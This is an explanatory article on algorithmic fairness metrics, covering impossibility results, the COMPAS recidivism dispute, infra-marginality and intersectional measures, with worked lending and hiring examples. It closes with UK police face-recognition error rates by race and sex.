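# Distributional harms of algorithmic systems and the limits of single fairness metrics

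## What do fairness metrics measure, and why do they conflict?

Banks use algorithmic systems to predict who will repay a loan, employers to rank job applicants, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. These systems range from simple points tables to large machine-learning models, but all of them turn recorded facts about a person into a score or a decision that can leave that person worse off. A distributional harm is a loss of money, opportunity, service or standing that using a system imposes on some people more than on others. Such losses often differ along a dimension of disadvantage, meaning a characteristic or circumstance along which people can be worse off, such as race, sex, age, disability, income or migration status. A characteristic is also a protected attribute where the law restricts discrimination based on it,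 as it does for race and sex.

A fairness metric is a number that compares a system's decisions or errors between groups. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, reports more than 20 proposed definitions. Kong also distinguishes allocative harms, such as economic loss, from representational harms, such as stereotypes that mark a group as inferior. Fairness metrics mainly concern allocation. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the search for a good metric to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold at once.

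### One lender, two groups

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. A model predicts whether each applicant will repay, and the lender approves everyone predicted to repay. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the lender eventually learns whether each approved applicant repaid and whether each rejected applicant would have.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
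| Approved, would repay (true positives) | 350 | 210 |
| Approved, would default (false positives) | 150 | 90 |
| Rejected, would repay (false negatives) | 150 | 90 |
| Rejected, would default (true negatives) | 350 | 610 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In this example, a positive prediction favors the applicant. A false positive is a loan that goes bad, and a false negative is a creditworthy applicant whom the lender turns away. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

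The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. In group A, 500 of 1,000 members receive it, a rate of 50%, and in group B, 300 of 1,000 do, a rate of 30%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so group B's is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 deserves scrutiny but does not by itself prove a legal violation. Group B would need a selection rate of at least 40% to reach 0.8. The rule comes from employment, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes how it became a general convention in fairness research, where a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a gap in selection rates large enough, by a stated test, to call for justification.

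The impact ratio depends on whether it compares approvals or rejections. If a lender approved 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates would be 0.92 and the lender would pass the four-fifths test, even though it rejected members of the second group five times as often.

Demographic parity holds when selection rates are equal, so this lender misses it by 20 percentage points. The criterion is popular partly because it needs no information about who would have repaid. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks adopt it. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a lender could satisfy demographic parity while accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants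 from the other, as long as the percentages matched. This can happen without intent, for instance when the lender has little past data on one of the groups.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds as an alternative. It requires both the true positive rate (the share of would-be repayers who get a loan) and the false positive rate (FPR, the share of would-be defaulters who get one) to be equal across groups. The true positive rate is 70% in both groups (350 of 500 in group A and 210 of 300 in group B). The false positive rate is 30% in group A (150 of 500) but about 13% in group B (90 of 700), so the lender fails equalised odds. The lender does satisfy equal opportunity, a weaker version that requires only equal true positive rates. The false negative rate (FNR), which is one minus the true positive rate, is 30% in both groups.

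Predictive parity holds when the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of approved applicants who repay, is the same for each group. Here the PPV is 70% in both groups.

Calibration is the counterpart of predictive parity for scores. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score repay at the same rate in each group. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once a lender sets a cut-off, because one group's approved members may score just above the cut-off and the other's far above it.

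So the same 2,000 decisions satisfy predictive parity and equal opportunity, and violate demographic parity, equalised odds and the four-fifths rule.

### Why the metrics conflict

One might hope that a better model would pass every test. Chouldechova showed why it generally cannot, with a piece of algebra that applies to any yes-or-no prediction. Let p be a group's base rate. True positives make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and false positives a share (1 − p) × FPR. Since PPV is the fraction of all positives that are true, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting that ratio equal to the quotient of the two shares and solving for the false positive rate gives:

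FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The lender's PPV is 0.7 and its FNR is 0.3 in both groups. With a base rate of 0.5, the identity gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.30. With a base rate of 0.3, it gives 0.3/0.7 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.13. The calculation does not depend on how the model works, so no redesign that keeps PPV and FNR equal across the groups can close the gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a computed example with the same base rates and a calibrated score, in which the groups' error rates differ at every cut-off.

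The lender could equalise the false positive rates by approving 120 more people in group B who would default. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 30%, so equalised odds would hold. Group B's selection rate would rise to 42% and its impact ratio to 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But only half of group B's borrowers would repay, against 70% of group A's, and the 120 additional borrowers would face the fees and damaged credit that follow a default. The lender would look fairer on two of the best-known metrics solely because it had made bad loans to group B. Real corrections are less crude. Hardt and colleagues keep the trained model and set a separate cut-off for each group, sometimes with some randomisation, to lose as little accuracy as possible, but the identity still applies to the result.

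Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the parallel result for scores. They set three conditions:

- calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.6, for example, 60% turn out positive;
- balance for the positive class: people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups;
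- balance for the negative class: people who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

These metrics conflict because calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If x is the average score among the group's positives and y is the average among its negatives, then p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, which rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). Two groups with the same x and the same y must therefore have the same base rate.

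There are two exceptions. When base rates are equal, the conditions can all hold, for example if everyone gets the same score. When prediction is perfect, x is 1 and y is 0, and the base rate drops out of the equation. Yes-or-no decisions allow a third exception, since a lender that made no bad loans would have a PPV of 1 and a false positive rate of zero in every group. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions approximately hold, the base rates must be approximately equal or the prediction approximately perfect. Their result applies to human judges as well as software because it makes no assumption about how anyone arrives at the scores.

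Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict for a related reason. A group's selection rate is p times the true positive rate plus (1 − p) times the false positive rate, where p is the group's base rate. If the true and false positive rates each match across groups but the base rates differ, the selection rates can match only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. Bargh and colleagues construct a hypothetical mortgage bank where this happens. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, as do 10% of the 2,000 younger ones, and the bank preselects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group. Both criteria hold exactly, but the bank's selection is no better than random at identifying who will repay.

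Smola and Smola complete these impossibility results by proving that, when base rates differ, no informative score short of a perfect one satisfies any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration. Most fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity in one group with its average in the other. Smola and Smola also prove that if the two groups' data differ in any respect, a system that passes any finite list of such criteria will fail some other one, even when base rates are equal. The result is mathematically sound, but under it any statistical difference between groups counts as possible unfairness, so the failed criterion may not correspond to anything people would complain about. They also show that adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the largest possible remaining violation, which is a reason to check several metrics and to be modest about what a pass means.

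### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems grew out of a public argument. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool made by the company Northpointe, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of its use in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched them to criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated any score above 4 as "higher risk". In this case, a positive prediction counts against the person who receives it. The percentages below follow from ProPublica's published counts.

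| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk label | 59% | 35% |
| Higher-risk label, among people with no new arrest (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label, among people with a new arrest (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a higher-risk label (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to have been labeled low risk. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for Black and white defendants. Outside researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp sided with the company in *False Positives, False Negatives,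 and False Analyses*, concluding that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias in the tool.

Chouldechova's analysis of the same data supports both sets of figures. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and met predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 and above, but its error rates differed by race across cut-offs. Her identity can also be used to estimate how much of the gap in false positive rates comes from base rates. If both groups had had ProPublica's overall PPV (61%) and false negative rate (37%), their false positive rates would have been about 42% and 26%. The observed rates of 45% and 23% are somewhat further apart, but most of the difference follows from base rates of 51% and 39%. Those base rates count arrests, which depend on policing as well as conduct.

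The gap in false positive rates can cause harm even though it has an arithmetical explanation. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a higher-risk label brings a longer penalty. She shows that, among defendants who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, if the label added ten months, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than their white counterparts.

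Kong sees the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe as one of principle, although it was framed as one about measurement. ProPublica assumed that errors should burden each group equally, while Northpointe assumed that people with equal risk should get equal scores. The theorems cannot settle which is right. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) draws the common conclusion that practitioners have to choose a trade-off to suit the setting, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives examples. When a screening test leads only to a second look, missed cases may matter most, which favors comparing false negative rates. In detention decisions, a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. A clinical score that a physician reads against a single cut-off must be calibrated to be usable.

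### Error rates and the spread of risk

Error rates depend on more than base rates. Imagine two further groups, C and D, in each of which 60% of applicants would repay. Everyone in group C has a 60% chance of repaying. In group D, half the applicants have a 90% chance and half have a 30% chance. The lender knows these chances exactly and approves anyone above 50%, regardless of group.

The lender therefore approves everyone in group C, including all those who will default, so the false positive rate is 100%. In group D it approves only the safer half. One in ten of those approved will default, and seven in ten of those rejected would have defaulted, so the false positive rate is 12.5%. The selection rates are 100% and 50%, and the PPVs are 60% and 90%. The lender fails nearly every fairness test even though it applied the same standard to everyone, the scores were perfectly calibrated, and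 the groups had equal base rates.

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. How decision-makers treat people close to the cut-off shows whether they apply the same standard to both groups. Error rates average over everyone on both sides of the cut-off, so they also depend on how risk is spread within each group.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) make a general case against many popular fairness metrics in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. In one example, they used survey data on about 15,000 US adults to estimate each person's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans had the disease. If doctors screen everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, they screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans, with false positive rates of 79% and 67%, so the policy violates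 both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the risk cut-off to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for White Americans. Some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then miss a useful test, and some White Americans at low risk would undergo one whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits for them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every pair of risk distributions, no policy that is best for each individual satisfies either criterion.

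The argument is strong for diabetes screening, where testing one patient takes nothing from another and most people would agree on the test's value, but it is weaker elsewhere. In an earlier text under the same title, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) acknowledge that a single cut-off may be the wrong policy when a decision burdens some people more than others, when resources are short, or when the decision affects third parties. The argument also assumes good estimates of risk.

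The spread of scores within a group depends on what the designer chose to measure. Group C might consist of people who are alike, or of safe and risky borrowers whom the lender cannot tell apart because it has so little information on them. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank could exploit this. Suppose Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, and more Black applicants live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. A bank that scored people by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history, would have calibrated scores and could use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants. This resembles redlining, the illegal refusal of loans by district, and a calibration test would not detect it.

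Hardt and colleagues argue for comparing error rates because a lender that must equalise them has a reason to gather better data on the group it predicts badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a higher false positive rate does not necessarily mean worse information. In their own predictions of violent reoffending, built from the Broward County data, a randomly chosen reoffender scored above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants, although the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. When they made the Black defendants' scores less accurate, the false positive rates became equal only once the 76% had fallen to 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Which Black defendants a court detained would then have depended more on luck than on how dangerous they were.

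The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests, since better information helps on either view. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, a more accurate classifier has a smaller infra-marginality problem. Equalised odds also becomes easier to meet as accuracy improves. Under the infra-marginality argument, however, a gap in error rates does not by itself prove that a decision-maker used a double standard. To find that out, an auditor has to examine the scores used to make the decisions and the data used to produce them.

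### What the metrics take as given

Every metric above starts from a table like the lender's, and someone has to make several choices before creating that table.

The result of a fairness metric depends partly on which groups it compares. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) finds that most existing measures cover a single attribute, usually with two values. A measure that compares only men with women can show no disparity even if older women or disabled men are treated worse.

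Fairness metrics also depend on the pool of cases. The lender's table has no row for people who never applied. Changing the pool can also change a metric without changing anyone's treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who begin to charge many Black people with minor drug offences. If courts release these low-risk defendants before trial, the false positive rate for Black defendants falls even though the policy arguably hurts Black people, because the number of people wrongly detained stays the same while the number who would not reoffend grows.

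Selection rates can be compared without a recorded outcome, but the other metrics depend on one, so any faults in the record affect them. Lenders do not learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid, and courts observe arrests rather than offences. Adjusting the record can also mislead. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data to make the base rates equal. The usual metrics then suggested parity, but a check against audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

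Finally, each table covers one decision by one decision-maker. If a lender rejects a creditworthy applicant, that counts as one false negative, whether the next bank approves the loan or every other bank refuses it too.

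## How can a system treat each group equally and still disadvantage people who belong to two?

Most fairness metrics compare groups along one attribute at a time, for example women with men. Some American courts have treated discrimination claims the same way, most famously in a case that five Black women brought against General Motors (GM) in St. Louis.

According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. It hired 6 more in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, GM cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378 under a "last hired, first fired" rule. About a quarter of all workers lost their jobs, but every Black woman in production did. The plaintiffs argued that the seniority rule prolonged the effects of GM's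 earlier refusal to hire Black women.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri rejected the combined claim, allowing a suit for "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". It found no past sex discrimination that the seniority rule could prolong, because GM had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, although those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim, after recommending that the plaintiffs join a separate race case against GM. The appeals court did not fully accept this reasoning. After two new Supreme Court decisions, it upheld part of the judgment on other grounds and sent the rest back to the trial court.

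In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) built a general argument on the case. She argued that the trial court had in effect defined sex discrimination by what happened to white women and race discrimination by what happened to Black men, so Black women were protected only where their experience matched one of the two. Although a white man's "reverse discrimination" claim also combines race and sex, Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected one for that reason.

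In another case Crenshaw discusses, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the court made the opposite mistake. It refused to let a Black woman represent all female employees because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She could then use statistics only on Black women, and there were too few Black women to prove a disparity.

Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at an intersection, which can come from any direction or from several at once. A Black woman may suffer what white women suffer, what Black men suffer, or both together. She may also suffer something aimed at Black women in particular. This last kind is called intersectional discrimination, a disadvantage that arises from a combination of attributes and is not the sum of the disadvantages attached to each.

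### Equal rates for each group, unequal rates for each combination

Suppose an employer screens 400 applicants, 100 from each of four subgroups. A subgroup consists of people who share a combination of attributes.

| Selected | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| White | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Both races | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

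The impact ratio is 1.0 for both sex and race. Yet Black women and white men are selected at a third of the rate of Black men and white women, an impact ratio of 0.33.

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to engineer a result. In their example, a system accepts every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. Such a pattern can arise without anyone intending it, and the researchers report that standard machine-learning methods produced similar violations on real data.

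*Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) illustrates the General Motors case with a table of the same shape, but the facts at the plant do not match the table. White men did not lose out there, and GM conceded that until May 1970 it had kept women off the assembly line except in one type of work. Comparing men with women would therefore have shown a large gap. The plaintiffs' combined claim failed because of how the judge read the law, not because the figures for each sex looked equal.

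If the four subgroups are equal in size, both sexes and both races can have exactly equal rates only if Black women and white men share one rate and Black men and white women share another. Black women therefore cannot fall behind unless white men do too. But auditors usually tolerate small gaps, and a harm to Black women alone can fall within that tolerance. Suppose the employer selects 30% of Black women and 50% of every other subgroup. It then selects 40% of women and 50% of men, and 40% of Black applicants and 50% of white ones. Both impact ratios are 0.8, so the employer just passes the four-fifths rule for sex and for race, while the ratio for Black women is 0.6.

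### Weighting subgroups by size

Kearns and colleagues responded with a stricter test, subgroup fairness. The auditor first chooses a collection of subgroups, which may overlap and may include whole groups such as women. For each subgroup g, α(g) is its share of the population, and β(g) is the absolute difference between its selection rate and the overall rate. The system passes at tolerance γ if, for every subgroup in the collection,

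α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ

In the four-cell example, each subgroup makes up a quarter of the applicants and its rate differs from the overall 40% by 20 percentage points. Multiplying these gives 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, so the employer fails at any tolerance below 0.05. A parallel version compares false positive rates and weights each subgroup by the share of the population that belongs to it and has a negative outcome.

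The collection of subgroups needs limits because otherwise, as Kearns and colleagues point out, one could accuse every imperfect system of unfairness to the "subgroup" of people it misclassified. Subgroups are weighted by size because the selection rate of a very small subgroup is hard to estimate from a sample. Hsu and colleagues call the weighting a "concession" to this difficulty.

The test can miss harm to small groups. Because β cannot exceed 1, a subgroup that makes up less than γ of the population can never fail, however its members are treated. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, consider a system that gives a favourable outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority's share of the population is p, the weighted gap is 0.7 × p × (1 − p). That is 0.175 when the minority is half the population, 0.063 when it is a tenth,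 and 0.007 when it is a hundredth. The system therefore appears fairer as the minority gets smaller, even though minority members still have a 10% chance of a favourable outcome.

### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues proposed differential fairness to remove the dependence on size. It extends the four-fifths rule to every combination of protected attributes and every possible outcome. A system is ε-differentially fair if, for each outcome y and each pair of subgroups i and j,

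e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | i) / P(y | j) ≤ e^ε

where P(y | i) is the probability that a member of subgroup i receives outcome y. The smallest ε that works is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two subgroups. If all probabilities are equal, ε is 0. An impact ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of 0.223.

In the four-cell example, the largest ratio is 60/20 = 3 for selection and 80/40 = 2 for rejection. ε is the natural log of the larger ratio, so it is ln 3, or about 1.10. Because ε covers both outcomes, it also reflects the disparity in rejections at the lender that passed the four-fifths test with approval rates of 98% and 90%. That lender's rejection rates of 2% and 10% give an ε of ln 5, or about 1.61.

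Foulds and colleagues prove that a system that meets the standard for all combinations of attributes also meets it for each attribute alone. A group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so it must lie between the highest and the lowest of them. But a system can meet the standard for each attribute and still fail it for the combinations, as in the four-cell example, where ε is 0 for sex alone and 0 for race alone.

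Single-attribute figures can even reverse the pattern found within subgroups. In an invented university example, which Foulds and colleagues adapted from medical data, applicants of gender A are admitted at a higher rate within each race (93% against 87% in one, 73% against 69% in the other). Yet gender B has the higher rate overall, 83% against 78%, because most of its applicants belong to the race with the higher admission rates. The ε is 0.23 for gender, 0.87 for race and 1.51 for the two combined.

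The same researchers trained classifiers to reduce ε and compared them with ordinary ones. On US census data, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.1%. The largest ratio between subgroups fell from about 5.2 to 1.5 when measured by average predicted probabilities, but only from 8.3 to 5.0 when measured by final yes-or-no decisions. The method did better on the COMPAS data, where accuracy fell from 70.0% to 68.6% and the largest ratio in final decisions fell from 2.5 to 1.2.

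Differential fairness treats every difference in outcomes between groups as unfair, which conflicts with the infra-marginality argument that groups may differ in real risk. Foulds and colleagues reply that poverty and discrimination often produce those differences, so a system that reproduces them perpetuates the unfairness. This reply assumes that people's potential does not differ much between groups. For those who doubt that assumption, they offer a narrower measure that counts only the inequality the system adds. It subtracts the ε already present in the data from the system's ε. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes how later researchers extended the definition from selection rates to true and false positive rates.

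### Separate penalties or a combined one

Both measures detect gaps between subgroups. Whether they detect intersectional discrimination in Crenshaw's sense is another matter, and Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, set out to test it. They start from three quantities. The sex effect is the selection rate of women minus that of men, and the race effect is the rate of Black people minus that of white people. The interaction is

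P(Black women) − P(white women) − P(Black men) + P(white men)

where P is a subgroup's selection rate. It is zero when being a woman costs Black and white applicants the same number of percentage points. Kanubala and Valera then define four types of discrimination:

- single-axis: either the sex effect or the race effect is nonzero, and the interaction is zero;
- multiple: the sex and race effects are both nonzero, and the interaction is zero;
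- intersectional: the interaction is nonzero, and the sex and race effects are both zero;
- compounded: all three are nonzero.

In the four-cell example, the interaction is 20 − 60 − 60 + 20 = −80 percentage points, and the sex and race effects are zero, so the discrimination is purely intersectional. The table compares this example with two other patterns, again with subgroups of equal size.

| | Opposite gaps | Two separate penalties | One penalised subgroup |
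|---|---|---|---|
| White men selected | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| White women selected | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Black men selected | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Black women selected | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Sex effect and race effect (points) | 0 and 0 | −20 and −20 | −10 and −10 |
| Interaction (points) | −80 | 0 | −20 |
| Type | Intersectional | Multiple | Compounded |
| Differential fairness (ε) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
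| Largest size-weighted gap | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The first two patterns get identical scores on both metrics, although one is purely intersectional and the other purely additive. This shows, without an experiment, that neither metric can identify the source of a gap.

The third pattern shows a weakness in the definitions. Sex makes no difference among white applicants and race makes none among men, so only Black women lose out. This is close to what Crenshaw meant by discrimination against Black women as Black women, but it counts as compounded under these definitions because the low rate for Black women lowers the averages for women and for Black applicants. When subgroups are equal in size, discrimination is purely intersectional only if white men lose exactly as much as Black women, which must be rare.

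Kanubala and Valera's real-world example is also not purely intersectional by their definition. They cite a field experiment by Weichselbaumer (2020), in which employers invited women with Turkish names to interviews less often than women with German-sounding names, and less often still if the women with Turkish names wore a headscarf. A Turkish name alone therefore reduced a woman's chances of an interview.

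### The synthetic loan experiment

To see how each type affects the metrics, Kanubala and Valera generated five artificial datasets of 10,000 loan applicants, with sex and race assigned at random. Each applicant had an education level, an income, savings, and a requested loan amount and duration, all of which could depend on sex and race. An applicant got the loan if a score calculated from the financial variables reached a threshold. The researchers introduced bias by shifting the threshold using three coefficients, one for sex, one for race, and one that applied only to Black women.

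| Dataset | Sex | Race | Black women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Kanubala and Valera first applied four metrics to the loan decisions. Demographic disparity is one minus the ratio of the lowest subgroup rate to the highest. Slift compares subgroups with each other, as differential fairness does, and elift compares each subgroup with the whole population. The fourth metric is the size-weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues. Scores were lowest on the single-axis dataset and rose across the intersectional, multiple and compounded datasets, in that order. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the metrics respond more strongly to additive bias than to interactions, and that audits may therefore underestimate intersectional harm.

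In a second test, the researchers varied the strength of the bias. All four metrics rose steadily when either the two separate effects or the interaction grew stronger. So the metrics respond to interactions, but the same score can come from either source.

Finally, they trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, on three-quarters of each dataset and applied eight metrics to its predictions for the rest, including smoothed differential fairness and gaps in true and false positive rates. The classifier was right about 94% of the time on every dataset. But in the multiple and compounded datasets, most metrics were higher for its predictions than for the original decisions, and demographic disparity and the false positive gap were above zero even where the researchers had added no bias.

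The ranking of the datasets is weaker evidence than it looks. The total shift for Black women is 1.75 in the multiple dataset, 2.00 in the intersectional one and 3.08 in the compounded one, so the compounded dataset's top score is unsurprising. The researchers also drew each dataset only once and rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 across the five datasets. This rescaling automatically puts the lowest-scoring dataset at zero, so the near-zero scores for the unbiased data cannot confirm that the metrics avoid false alarms.

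### Additive on which scale?

Another difficulty is that Kanubala and Valera define their types by adding and subtracting probabilities, but generate the data by adding terms to a score and then applying a cut-off. Effects that are additive on one of these scales are generally not additive on the other.

Suppose an employer selects 90% of white men, 75% of white women, 75% of Black men and 50% of Black women. Compared with the rate for white men, the rate is 15 percentage points lower for white women and for Black men, and 40 points lower for Black women. The gap for Black women is 10 points larger than the other two gaps combined, so the interaction is −10 points. The odds of selection are 9 to 1 for white men, 3 to 1 for white women and for Black men, and 1 to 1 for Black women. Being a woman divides the odds by three, being Black divides them by three, and being both divides them by nine,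 so the interaction is zero when measured in log-odds, the scale many statistical models use.

The sign of the interaction can also change. If the same two penalties apply in a more selective job, where the employer selects 50% of white men, the rates become 25% for white women and Black men and 10% for Black women. Measured in percentage points, the interaction is now +10, as if belonging to both groups reduced the disadvantage.

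This matters for the loan experiment because its datasets do not match the definitions they are meant to represent. In the multiple dataset, adding two shifts in the score will usually produce some interaction in the probabilities. In the intersectional dataset, the direct shift applies only to Black women, so it also moves the averages for women and for Black applicants, which the definition of intersectional discrimination requires to be zero. This dataset is therefore compounded under Kanubala and Valera's definitions.

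The choice of scale matters only when each attribute carries its own penalty and the question is whether the combined penalty is larger than the sum of the two. If a penalty falls on only one subgroup, or if being a woman helps white applicants and hurts Black ones, the interaction remains on any scale that keeps the rates in the same order.

### The objection to listing subgroups

Kong argued in 2022 that researchers who equate intersectional fairness with equal rates across subgroups focus on intersecting categories, such as race and sex, and neglect intersecting forms of oppression, such as racism and sexism. In a table of selection rates, "Black woman" and "white man" are two cells of the same kind, and the rates in every cell can be equal while the conditions that disadvantage Black women remain unchanged. Kong also argued that an auditor must either keep splitting subgroups without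 end or stop at an arbitrary point, which allows gerrymandering to return.

Foulds and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They chose equal outcomes as the goal because they attribute most differences between groups to structural disadvantage. But their metric measures only the resulting gap, and they acknowledge that it can't be used to tell whether discrimination caused it. Kanubala and Valera want researchers to also use causal models to separate the effects of each attribute from the effect of their interaction.

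Crenshaw's argument partly supports the simpler measures. She compared courts that demand proof of whether race or sex caused an injury to someone who calls an ambulance only after identifying the driver at fault. Skid marks do not always show which car did the damage, and the victim goes untreated in the meantime. A subgroup table can establish that Black women lose out, even though it cannot explain why, and the plaintiff in *Moore* struggled to provide this kind of evidence. Knowing the cause matters more for choosing a remedy than for establishing the harm.

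### Face recognition

Face recognition provides some of the clearest real-world evidence on sex and race together. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies people as male or female from a photograph, and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. The study prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to begin testing for demographic differences in 2019, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NIST examined 189 algorithms from 99 vendors. In searches of one face against many, African American women were the most likely to receive a false match, according to the trade publication ID Tech Wire.

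In December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, published a more recent official test of the Cognitec software that police use for face searches of the UK's Police National Database. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). At the setting police used, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database.

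The errors were very uneven. A press report in the AI Incident Database gives NPL's false positive identification rates at a lower setting. The rate is the share of searches that return a match when the person is not in the database being searched.

| People searched for | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

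The average for Black people describes neither sex well, since the rate for Black women was about 25 times that for Black men. The quoted figures do not separate white women from white men, but they still limit how much of the gap separate penalties for race and sex could explain. If half the white subjects were women, the rate for white women was at most 0.08%. Adding the two penalties would then predict a rate below 0.5% for Black women, whose actual rate was 9.9%. Almost the whole gap in percentage points is therefore due to an interaction between race and sex. If the gap is measured as a ratio, the size of the interaction depends on the separate rates for white women and white men, because a very low rate for white men would make each penalty look much larger.

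A person who is falsely matched risks becoming a suspect. The Home Office stresses that trained staff check every match by eye and that the police do not treat a match as evidence. Its summary gives no false match rates by sex and race, and states only that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly match people from some demographic groups.

The size of the disparity depends on the setting as well as the software. ID Tech Wire reports that an earlier NPL study of a different algorithm found no statistically significant demographic differences in accuracy at the settings used by London's Metropolitan Police. The national database used a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which Biometric Update notes the company had since updated several times. The Home Office has chosen a replacement from Idemia for a new national service. A second Home Office *Summary*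 (2025) reports that NPL found settings at which the Idemia algorithm combines high accuracy with no significant demographic variation.

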